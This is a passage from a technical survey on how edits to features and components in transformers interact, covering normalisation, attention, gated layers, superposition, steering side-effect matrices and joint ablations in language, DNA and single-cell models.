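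Vaidvanathan and colleagues also tested how interactions grow with distance. They took attention heads in GPT-2 small and gradually moved each head's output from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The interaction between the head and the rest of the model grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula predicts when only one of the two changes gets larger.

These interactions are large enough to change which heads look important. One can score a head either by corrupting it in a normal run or by restoring it in a run on a different prompt, and the two scores differ by exactly the interaction. When the two prompts differed by a single word, the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a name-completion task with less similar prompts, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15.

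### Normalisation

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward layer reads it. Current models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen commonly use RMSNorm. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the root mean square of them all, then multiplies each by a learned weight. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. With either method, the value a layer reads for one coordinate depends on all the others.

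Suppose we divide the activation (1, 0, 0) by its length, which is a constant multiple of its root mean square. Edit A adds 2 to the second coordinate and edit B adds 2 to the third.

| Edits applied | Activation | Length | First coordinate after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A only | (1, 2, 0) | 2.236 | 0.447 |
| B only | (1, 0, 2) | 2.236 | 0.447 |
| both | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 0.333 |

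The edits are at right angles to each other, and neither changes the first coordinate. Yet their interaction is 0.333 − 0.447 − 0.447 + 1 = 0.44. Each edit alone lowers the reading by 0.553, so adding the effects would predict a negative reading. Dividing a positive coordinate by a length can't give a negative number, so the joint effect is subadditive.

The small-edit formula also fails badly in this example. At (1, 0, 0) the second derivative that links the second and third coordinates is zero. Edits of 0.1 give an interaction below 0.0001, but edits of 2, which are 20 times as large, give an interaction about 6,000 times as large. A test with only weak edits would therefore have missed the large interaction.

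*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) demonstrates the rescaling in models that generate video. Some tokens there have one coordinate far larger than the rest. Erasing that coordinate strengthened the output of both the attention and feed-forward layers at that token, and amplifying it progressively weakened their output. Layers also get no information about how long the stream is. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness" and notes that when the stream is long, a layer may write too little to make a difference. An edit that lengthens the stream can therefore shrink what later layers read and also dilute what they write.

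Normalisation doesn't seem to be the main cause, though, at least in GPT-2. Baroni (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every normalisation layer from the GPT-2 models, which raised the largest model's loss by only 0.03. Each component's direct contribution to the logits could then be calculated exactly. But attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an edit from the gradient, did not become significantly more accurate, so much of the curvature must come from other parts of the model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* similarly found that backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 81% of the importance they gain when other heads are ablated, even with the normalisation scale frozen.

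### Attention multiplies pairs of features

An attention head decides how much information to move from one token to another by giving each pair of positions a score. The position that receives information supplies a vector called the query, and the position it might read from supplies a key. The score is their dot product. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replace each activation with its SAE features and multiply out. Apart from constants and error terms, this gives

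$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, s_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the query position, $b_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the key position, and $s_{ij}$ comes from the head's weights.

If $a_i = 2$, $b_j = 3$ and $s_{ij} = 0.5$, this pair contributes 3 to the score. Ablating either feature removes all 3, and ablating both also removes 3, so the joint effect is subadditive. If an experimenter instead steers the features from 0 to 2 and 3, neither edit alone changes this term, but together they add 3, so the joint effect is superadditive. The interaction is +3 in both cases, and $\delta_1^\top H\,\delta_2$ gives it exactly because the second derivatives of a product of two variables are constant.

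Two edits at the same key position don't interact in the attention score if the query stays fixed, because the score is then linear in the key features. But a steering vector added at every token changes both queries and keys, so the score contains a term that is quadratic in the vector. Doubling the steering strength can therefore more than double its effect on the score.

The attention head then applies two more nonlinear steps. It first converts its scores into weights that add up to one, so raising one position's score lowers the other positions' weights. With only two positions, the weight follows the same S-shaped curve as the probability of one of two tokens. The head then multiplies each weight by the information it copies from that position. A feature that affects the weights can therefore interact with a feature that the head copies.

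Kamath and colleagues tested this account in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The responsible heads matched query features on the second "Aunt" with key features on "Sally", including one for names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed this feature from the keys alone, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. In another test, the team asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads had a high score when the colour matched the fruit, and others when it didn't. Strengthening "red" and weakening "yellow" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Both experiments support the idea that query and key features multiply, but neither compares single edits with a joint one, so they don't show how large the interactions are.

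The same team's earlier maps of how features influence one another left these pairs out. The team had treated the attention weights as fixed to keep the effects of features linear, which removes the multiplication from the analysis.

With tens of thousands of features, the double sum has an enormous number of terms, but a few may account for most of the score. When the text mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue", Kamath and colleagues found two strong matches. "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and the aunt-or-uncle name feature matched its counterpart. The cross terms between these two matches were weak. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, likewise find that high scores arise when query and key features align within a few low-dimensional subspaces. The values of $s_{ij}$ can also be calculated without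 prompts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses only the weights to calculate the query and key that each feature contributes to the next layer's heads. That could help experimenters pick pairs to test, although it leaves out interactions that arise in later layers.

### Gated feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers in many current models contain a similar multiplication. A gated layer passes its input through two branches, applies an activation function to one of them, and multiplies the results. Suppose the branches have values 3 and 2 for some hidden unit, so the unit outputs 6. Suppose also that edit A changes only one branch and edit B changes only the other.

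| Edits | A only | B only | Both | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| each lowers its branch by 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | −5 | −4 |
| each raises its branch by 1 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 3 = 12 | +5 | +6 |

The interaction equals the product of the two changes, which is +1 in both rows. The joint effect is subadditive when the edits lower the branches and superadditive when they raise them. Two features that combine one way under ablation therefore may not combine the same way under steering.

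*Structure is not mechanism* describes each output of a gated layer as a table of products between inputs. A simpler approximation keeps only the table's diagonal and drops the cross terms between different units. These cross terms can be large, especially in models trained on DNA, so the paper calculates the full table.

Edits many layers apart can also interact. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for single coordinates of attention-head outputs that would make a model translate English words into French without examples. In Llama 3.2 3B, they took the 16 coordinates with the largest benefit predicted from gradients, and steered some of them alone and in pairs from different layers. A few lowered the correct word's score instead of raising it, and the pairs interacted. Their search method therefore recalculates the gradients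 after each round of changes. With this method, changing 1 to 64 coordinates, under 0.1% of the total, was usually enough to make a model carry out a task.

### Two threshold circuits

A sum followed by a threshold can create interactions, just as a product can. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each worth 1 when present, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 1.5, the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are present, so it works as an AND gate. With a threshold of 0.5, either input is enough, so it works as an OR gate.

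| Circuit | Neither removed | One removed | Both removed | Interaction | Joint effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both inputs) | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | subadditive |
| OR (either input is enough) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | superadditive |

In the AND circuit, removing either input lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. In the OR circuit, removing one input has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1. The OR circuit resembles synthetic lethality in genetics, and the AND circuit resembles a protein complex that stops working when it loses any one part.

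The two circuits differ only in their threshold. A third input that adds 1 to the total turns the AND gate into an OR gate, because the unit then needs only one of the original inputs. The same two features will therefore be superadditive on prompts where the third input is absent and subadditive on prompts where it is present.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates in GPT-2 small. The model's task was to finish a sentence about two people with the name that had appeared only once. The researchers classified each component's incoming connections as AND, OR or ADDER (whose inputs contribute separately), then removed one or two at random. Removing two inputs did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one input of an OR gate had little effect.

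These results partly follow from how the connections were sorted. A connection counted as OR if corrupting it in a normal run seemed harmless but restoring it in a corrupted run helped, so removing it alone was bound to do little. It is also unclear from the study how common each gate is, because one search method found nearly equal numbers of all three types and another found far more ADDER connections. The study also found, less circularly, that the inputs to OR gates almost always came from heads with the same function, while the inputs to AND gates usually came from heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two, which may help explain why additive predictions often work reasonably well.

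### Superposition: overlap with and without an interaction

Superposition means that a model holds more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. It works because only a few features are active at a time, so they seldom interfere with one another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, where at most two can be at right angles. If the three directions are spread evenly around a circle, pushing the activation by 1 along one of them changes its projection onto each of the others by −0.5.

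This kind of overlap causes side effects but no interaction. Suppose a later layer reads a third feature by projecting the activation onto a direction $u$. Two edits change that reading by

$$u^\top(\delta_1 + \delta_2) = u^\top\delta_1 + u^\top\delta_2$$

The reading changes even though nobody meant to edit the third feature, but the changes add exactly.

Steering vectors that researchers describe as interfering may only overlap. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports overlaps between vectors for conversational tones in Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones, was −0.45 for "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". If someone adds the concise and expert vectors at equal strength, the activation moves only 55% as far along each direction as it would with that vector alone. For casual and empathetic,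 it moves 146% as far. Single edits predict these figures exactly, since the concise vector alone already pushes the activation away from "expert". A shortfall counts as an interaction only if some of it remains after subtracting the side effect that each vector has by itself.

A nonlinear step after the overlap changes this. Suppose a unit responds to the third feature only when its reading exceeds 1, and outputs the excess. Two steering edits each have strength 2 and a cosine of 0.4 with that feature's direction. Either edit alone raises the reading from 0 to 0.8, which leaves the output at 0. Together they raise the reading to 1.6, and the output is 0.6. Testing each edit separately would therefore not reveal the problem. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) analyses neurons in this way, using a dictionary that covers several layers at once. It treats a neuron's output as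 a function of which features are present, with their inputs added before the nonlinearity, and splits the result into contributions from single features and pairs.

Less overlap should therefore reduce both problems. Two random directions in a stream of 768 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size, so most pairs of features could be nearly perpendicular. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that an edit to one feature distorts the output only slightly when the dictionary's directions are almost orthogonal. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, suggest that overlap doesn't explain every steering failure. They identified statistics that predict how well a steering vector works in real models, then studied them in artificial data with known feature directions. The best statistic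 correlated strongly (0.91) with how closely the steering vector matched the true direction, but hardly at all (−0.01) with the largest overlap in the dictionary. Their experiment concerned a vector's effect on its own target, not its side effects.

### Orthogonal directions can still affect each other

If two directions are orthogonal, removing one leaves the activation's projection onto the other unchanged at that layer. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether this also holds in later layers. They took a direction associated with refusing requests and trained a second, orthogonal direction that also influenced refusal. Using 128 prompts, they ablated each direction in turn and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction weakened the other in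 later layers, so orthogonal directions can still influence each other through the layers after the edit.

They propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating one doesn't change the cosine between the activation and the other at any layer. By penalising such changes during training, they found refusal directions that barely affected each other. Even this standard doesn't guarantee additive effects on behaviour, because it only concerns how strongly each direction appears in the activations. Two signals that don't affect each other for twenty layers can still interact in an AND gate, or in the nonlinear function that converts logits into probabilities.

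*Parasite Features* (2026) calls two directions causally independent only if they stand for unrelated things in the training data and moving along one does not shift the decision boundary that the other sets. The paper adds that a model may contain mechanisms that normally offset one direction's influence on another. An edit could disturb that balance, so two features that seem independent on ordinary prompts may interact when edited.

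Some artificial transformers keep orthogonal directions independent. Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, gives each variable its own orthogonal subspace, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found no interaction above 0.00001 in 99 of them. In the others, interactions could arise only where an operation combined two changed quantities, for example by comparing two counts. The directions stayed independent both because they were orthogonal and because each operation ignored everything outside its own inputs. Trained transformers lack the second property, because normalisation alone makes every layer's input depend on the whole activation. Methods validated only on compiled models may therefore fail on trained ones, where interactions are common.

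## What else does a single feature edit change?

A single edit can change many behaviours. Ong and colleagues recorded the side effects of their steering vectors in three open language models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). For each model, they made a cross-effect matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The matrix covers 67 behaviours, which is unusually broad. The SteerScope test suite in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) has eleven side-effect metrics.

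### Building the cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours include asking clarifying questions, giving examples, using humour and detecting harmful intent. Many can only appear in the right situation, since a model can't calm a user who isn't upset. Ong and colleagues therefore wrote 96 prompts in six sets of 16, including ambiguous requests, coding problems, angry complaints and questions that sound dangerous but may be legitimate.

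For each behaviour, they found the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, at which the model still wrote coherent text. They picked five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generated four answers to each prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

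They then fitted a straight line for each prompt, relating the score $s$ on one behaviour to the strength $\alpha$ of steering another:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}$$

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for giving examples are 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.5. The slope is 0.17 per step, so the score changes by 0.68 over the full range of four steps. Each entry in the matrix is the average of these slopes over all prompts. To compare entries, Ong and colleagues multiply each by the width of its range. The result describes the change from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification, about twice the change from the unedited model to full strength.

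Some vectors didn't reliably change even their target behaviour, so only 52, 52 and 47 behaviours count as steered in the three models. That still leaves more than 3,000 possible side effects to test per model. If none were real, a 5% significance threshold would flag more than 150 by chance. Ong and colleagues used a stricter procedure that limits the expected share of false positives among the effects declared significant (the false discovery rate) to 5%.

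The data curved only slightly, so straight lines fitted them well. But the number of side effects probably depends on how strongly one steers. In simulations of *E. coli* and yeast metabolism, *Alleles of a gene differ in pleiotropy* found that mutations that only weaken a gene often affect fewer traits than deleting it does. Gentle steering may likewise have fewer detectable side effects than steering as strongly as possible while keeping the text coherent.

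### Common side effects with a shared pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody asked for) by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, steering with random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points. Ong and colleagues also constructed the matrix twice, from separate halves of the prompts, and the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

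In each matrix, a single profile of changes, scaled up, scaled down or reversed for each steered behaviour, explains about 64% of the variance. The profile consists of more initiative, more examples and more step-by-step teaching, with fewer punchy or minimal answers. Many steering vectors therefore seem to partly control how much the model elaborates. Answer length alone accounts for at most 19% of the measured effects, and the profile remained when the researchers removed the judge's usual response to length.

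Correcting for elaboration would still miss many side effects, because 43 to 50% of the significant ones came mostly from other patterns. In the two Gemma models, most side effects on safety behaviours also fell outside the elaboration pattern, while in Qwen2.5-7B most fell within it.

The dominant pattern may also depend on the choice of prompts. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020) found a similar dependence on environment in yeast, in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*. A few inferred traits were enough to predict the fitness of hundreds of mutants near the conditions in which they had evolved, but traits that hardly mattered there could matter a great deal in distant environments.

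Geneticists distinguish two reasons why a mutation might affect several traits. In vertical pleiotropy, the traits are already linked, as when a mutation raises cholesterol and thereby the risk of heart disease. In horizontal pleiotropy, the mutation affects traits that otherwise vary independently. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* (Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two by checking whether traits also vary together among genetically identical cells. It identifies 41 regions of the yeast genome that influence cell shape, 36 of which affect more than one measured trait, and reports that both kinds of pleiotropy were common.

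Ong and colleagues ran a comparable check by scoring answers from the unsteered models. The strongest shared pattern in those answers explained only 8.6 to 10.0% of the variance and only weakly resembled the elaboration pattern. Steering therefore seems to make behaviours change together that vary fairly independently in ordinary answers, which is closer to horizontal pleiotropy. The comparison isn't exact, because the unsteered answers came from many different prompts. Repeated answers to one prompt would be a better match for identical cells grown in the same conditions.

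### Why the cosine between steering vectors is a poor guide

The side effects of steering often differ depending on which of two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs, and nearly all of these held up in stricter tests. A high cosine between two steering vectors is commonly taken to mean that steering one behaviour should also strengthen the other, but cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these differences.

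If two features affect each other with opposite signs, no symmetric measure of similarity can predict both effects correctly. The cosine between vectors A and B, for example, is the same in either order, so it gives the same prediction for both effects and must get the sign of at least one wrong.

Opposite signs can arise even in a completely linear model, because the direction that produces a behaviour need not be the direction that reveals it. Suppose steering adds $v_A = (1, 0)$ for behaviour A and $v_B = (0, 1)$ for behaviour B. Later layers express each behaviour according to the activation's dot product with a second vector, $r_A = (1, -1)$ or $r_B = (1, 1)$. Then

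$$v_A^\top r_A = 1, \quad v_B^\top r_B = 1, \quad v_A^\top r_B = 1, \quad v_B^\top r_A = -1$$

The steering vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$ strengthen behaviours A and B respectively. Steering with $v_A$ also strengthens B, but steering with $v_B$ weakens A. The cosine between the vectors is zero, which would suggest no side effects. The effects of the two vectors add exactly when combined, so an asymmetric side effect is not evidence that the edits interact.

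Ong and colleagues measured how much the cosine explains by leaving out one behaviour at a time, fitting a line from cosine to side effect on the remaining pairs, and predicting the effects involving the missing behaviour. The raw cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several variants reached 23% by first whitening the vectors, which rescales them to correct for their tendency to point in similar directions. Whitening helped in the Gemma models but not in Qwen2.5-7B, so one would need the measured matrix to know which version to use.

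Cosine similarity also failed as a safety check. Steering vectors with a higher cosine similarity to the refusal direction did not tend to increase refusal, so a low cosine similarity is not evidence that a vector has no effect on refusal.

### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that uses one vector for producing a behaviour and another for detecting it, as in the example above. It requires no steered answers. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, with the judge's scores, and recorded the activations both at the layer where they would add a steering vector and four or five layers later.

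From these data they fitted two linear models. The first is a set of probes, one vector $r_j$ per behaviour, that predict the judge's score for behaviour $j$ from the later activation. The second is a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. To forecast the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$, they pass the steering vector through $W$ and compare the result with the probe:

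$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, r_j\rangle = (W v_i)^\top r_j$$

A positive result predicts that steering will strengthen the behaviour, and a negative result predicts that steering will weaken it. Swapping the two behaviours changes both vectors in the formula, so the forecast can change sign. The formula needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, so it also works for behaviours that nobody can steer.

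The table gives the average rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects when each steered behaviour is left out in turn.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine between steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| probe, without $W$ | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| full forecast | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| probe, with the measured change in activation | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
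| copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| estimated ceiling from measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast beats the cosine in all three models but remains far below the ceiling. Most of the shortfall comes from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and applied the probes to the real change in activation, the correlation rose in Gemma-3-12B but fell slightly in the other two models. A probe trained on ordinary text may be inaccurate on the unusual activations that steering produces. If a measured matrix is already available, copying the side effects of the most similar behaviour in it gives a better prediction than the forecast.

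Ong and colleagues also checked the signs of the top tenth of predicted effects. The forecast got 68%, 78% and 71% of them right in the three models, while always guessing the more common sign would get 50 to 58% right. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that the forecast is better than the raw cosine, which got 66%, 75% and 67% of the signs right among its own top tenth of predictions. A matched comparison found no significant difference between the two methods. The forecast has clearer advantages in ranking all of a behaviour's side effects and in covering behaviours that have no steering vector.

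### How much the forecast leaves out

The forecast predicts the order and sign of score changes, but not their size in points. It is also worse at finding the largest side effects than a simple average over the other steered behaviours. When each method was used to pick the five behaviours with the largest predicted changes, 42 to 54% of the average's picks were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25 to 34% of the forecast's. Some behaviours respond to almost any steering. The affected behaviour explained 34 to 49% of the variation in effect size, and the steered behaviour only 5 to 15%. Unlike the forecast, the average requires a measured matrix.

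The main results also cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably in ordinary text. With all 67 behaviours included, the rank correlations for a new steered behaviour fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

Every score in the matrix and every probe depends on the judge, which is a language model. A second language model from another company agreed closely with it, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers both scored. Human ratings gave weaker support. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the agreement met a standard set in advance for only four. Both models could misread a behaviour in the same way, and the matrix would then show a side effect on something other than the behaviour it names.

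### Removing one SAE feature in different contexts

Removing a single SAE feature can change much of what happens later in the model, even though SAE features are supposed to be narrower than a steering vector for a broad behaviour. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed each of 4,065 features at one layer of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. On average, each removal notably changed 343 features across three later layers, though 72 features affected more than 1,000 others each and eight affected none. Each removal was tested on only 20 cells, so noise may account for some of these effects.

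Such counts don't reveal whether a feature has the same effect every time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, study this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They take a prompt on which a feature is active and run the model twice from the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, once with the feature and once without it. The difference in logits is the feature's effect on that prompt:

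$$\Delta_c = \phi_c\big(\bar h_c - f_j(h_c)\, v_j\big) - \phi_c(\bar h_c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $\bar h_c$ is the reconstruction, and $\phi_c$ is the rest of the model, which turns an activation into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The removed contribution always points along $v_j$, and only its length varies between prompts. Any variation in the direction of $\Delta_c$ must therefore come from the later layers.

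Repeating this on up to 64 prompts gives a set of effects for each feature. The researchers scale every effect to length 1 and average the cosines between all pairs. If the average is at least 0.80, they call the feature a directed ray, which means that removing it pushes the logits the same way nearly every time. Otherwise they check whether the effects form another regular shape, such as a line along which the effect sometimes reverses, several clusters, or a space of a few dimensions.

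One study examined three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features, and compared two kinds of feature. Value-like features carry a fixed fact, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation whose answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier.

| | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| features with enough data | 10,632 | 239 |
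| directed rays | 25 | 3 |
| effects within a few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |

Directed rays were very rare in both groups. This is expected for pointer-like features. If a feature helps the model copy a word, removing it may lower the logit for "apple" on one prompt and for "car" on another. These two effects have a cosine of zero even though the feature does the same job both times. It is more surprising that so few value-like features had a consistent effect. About 19% of them had effects that stayed within a few dimensions, but most of these could still push the logits in several different ways.

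The labels depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and many features fit no label, including 159 of the 239 pointer-like ones. The study also covers only one layer of one model. But *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) found similar inconsistency when steering features instead of removing them. It measured consistency as the absolute cosine between a feature's effect on each prompt and its average effect. Even among features predicted to behave well, this averaged only about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.6 in GPT-2 small and 0.9 in the even smaller Pythia-70M.

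Duan could partly predict which features would disturb many others, using statistics collected before any steering. The best predictor in GPT-2 small was how closely a feature's decoder direction resembled those of other features, as one would expect from superposition. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits. The inputs that activate a feature don't always show what steering it will do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a score for finding relevant features and the measured effect of steering them had opposite signs in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

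The effects of deleting a gene also depend on context. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the same 100 regulatory genes in two yeast strains whose genomes differ by about 0.5% (*Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*). For a typical deletion, only 15% of the genes whose activity changed in one strain also changed in the other. These shared effects were about ten times as likely as the unshared ones to involve a direct target of the deleted gene. Similarly, side effects of a feature edit that recur across prompts or models may be a better clue to what the feature does than side effects that don't recur.

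The inconsistent effects of SAE features are compatible with the reproducible matrix because the two studies measured different things. Ong and colleagues added a vector at every token, judged whole answers and averaged over 96 prompts, while Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at one token and compared the logits for the entire vocabulary. An edit can consistently make answers more concise even if it affects different words on each prompt. But averaging can hide side effects that occur only in certain situations. In Gemma-3-4B, the differences between prompt sets reproduced poorly, with a correlation of 0.28 between the two halves of the data. The matrix is therefore a more reliable guide to typical side effects than to side effects on a particular kind of request.

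### From single edits to joint edits

Adding two behaviours' rows of the matrix correctly predicts the side effects of steering both at once only if those side effects add. If steering A changes behaviour C by $M_{AC}$ and steering B changes it by $M_{BC}$, the predicted change from steering both is $M_{AC} + M_{BC}$. The matrix can't be used to check this prediction because every entry comes from a single edit.

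Joint effects need cautious interpretation because many steering vectors in the matrix affect the same few sensitive behaviours, so two vectors will often push the same score. In Gemma-3-4B, steering at full strength towards clear policy explanations raises initiative by about 0.55 points over the unedited model, and steering towards more secure code raises it by about 0.46. If these effects were additive, the two vectors together would raise initiative by about 1.0 point. An answer that already scores 3.5 can't gain a full point on a scale that ends at 4, so the joint effect on it must be subadditive, whatever happens inside the model.

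When Hoang and colleagues removed nine features of one SAE together, the model's accuracy on a word-classification task fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine similarly active features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average. The nine features therefore matter as a group, but the researchers didn't compare the drop with the sum of nine single removals, so it could have come from nine separate contributions or from features that compensate for one another.

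## What happens when two features or components are removed together?

Only a few experiments on neural networks report all four scores in the interaction formula, and they found opposite effects. In a model of DNA, two components that hardly matter alone are vital as a pair. In a model of single cells, removing several features together nearly always has a smaller effect than the single removals would suggest.

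### Two rows of weights in a DNA model

*Structure is not mechanism* reports the largest interaction, which is in DNABERT-2. The edited parts are rows of the last weight matrix in a gated feed-forward layer. Each row computes one coordinate of what the layer adds to the residual stream, so setting a row to zero stops the layer from writing to that coordinate. The researchers chose ten rows with unusually large outputs. They took 256 stretches of human DNA, each 600 letters long, hid 15% of the tokens, and measured how well the model predicted the 4,453 hidden ones.

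Removing rows 264 and 294 of layer 9 separately raised the loss by 0.0218 and 0.0064, while removing both raised it by 2.0400, or 72 times the sum. The interaction, which is the excess over that sum, falls from 2.0118 to 0.0528 when both rows keep half their weights. The formula for small edits would predict a quarter of the full interaction, or about 0.50. Most of the damage must therefore occur between half strength and complete removal.

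The researchers also tested how well different models predict the effect of editing several of the ten rows at once. They measured 118 combinations, used 78 to fit the models and 20 to tune them, and kept 20 for testing. They then repeated the analysis with 100 other splits of the same data. The table gives $R^2$ on the test combinations. A value of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse.

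| Prediction | Half suppression, original split | Half suppression, median of 100 splits | Full removal, median of 100 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| summed single effects | −0.023 | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| fitted additive model | 0.517 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| additive model plus all 45 pairs | 0.888 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Adding up the effects of damaging each row alone did not usefully predict the combined effect, even at half strength. A fitted additive model predicted it much better because its coefficients reflect how each row behaves when other rows are also damaged. Adding pair terms lowered the average prediction error in all 100 splits at both strengths. The largest of the 45 pair coefficients was for rows 264 and 294, although the fitting data did not include the direct test of that pair.

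The comparison omits an important alternative, a model that adds the individual effects and then applies a curve to the sum. Rows 264 and 294 raise the loss both separately and together, so such a curve could account for their interaction. The researchers tried multiplying all the summed effects by one constant, which gave a median $R^2$ of about 0.3, but multiplying by a constant can't produce a curve. So some of the pairwise model's advantage may come from a general curve rather than from specific pairs.

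### Three pairs in one layer of a language model

The same study found more varied interactions in SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. The researchers removed 36 rows of layer 7 one at a time. Removing row 227 raised the loss by 698.9%, row 161 by 287.2% and row 749 by 2.2%. They then removed these three rows in pairs.

| Rows removed | Sum of single increases | Joint increase | Joint effect divided by sum |
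|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | 0.88 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | 1.10 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | 0.007 |

The first pair is mildly subadditive and the second mildly superadditive. In the third, removing row 749 undoes almost all the damage from removing row 161. Geneticists would call this suppression. A curved scale can't explain it, because removing row 749 raises the loss slightly in the intact model but lowers it a lot in a model without row 161.

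A programming error, such as restoring row 161 before testing the pair, could produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore repeated all the measurements with separately written code and in both orders, and got the same values. They don't know what mechanism causes the pattern. The two rows have a cosine of 0.395, the highest of any pair among the 200 largest rows in the layer, so they don't cancel by pointing in opposite directions.

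These results come from one layer of one language model, SmolLM2. A similar analysis of six rows in Phi-3, another language model, did not determine the response to full removal. The SmolLM2 results still show that the sign of one interaction is not enough to predict the sign of another, even in the same layer.

### Features from the same pathway in a cell model

In Geneformer, the transformer trained on gene activity in cells, Kendiukhov removed SAE features instead of weights. The experiment used eight triples of features from layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven triples, all three features had labels from the same biological pathway, such as cell division or the transport of vesicles. The eighth combined features for DNA damage and cell division. For each triple, Kendiukhov tested all seven ways of removing one, two or three features in 200 cells, and measured how features at layer 17 changed.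 The results are ratios of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects:

$$R_{ABC} = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|}$$

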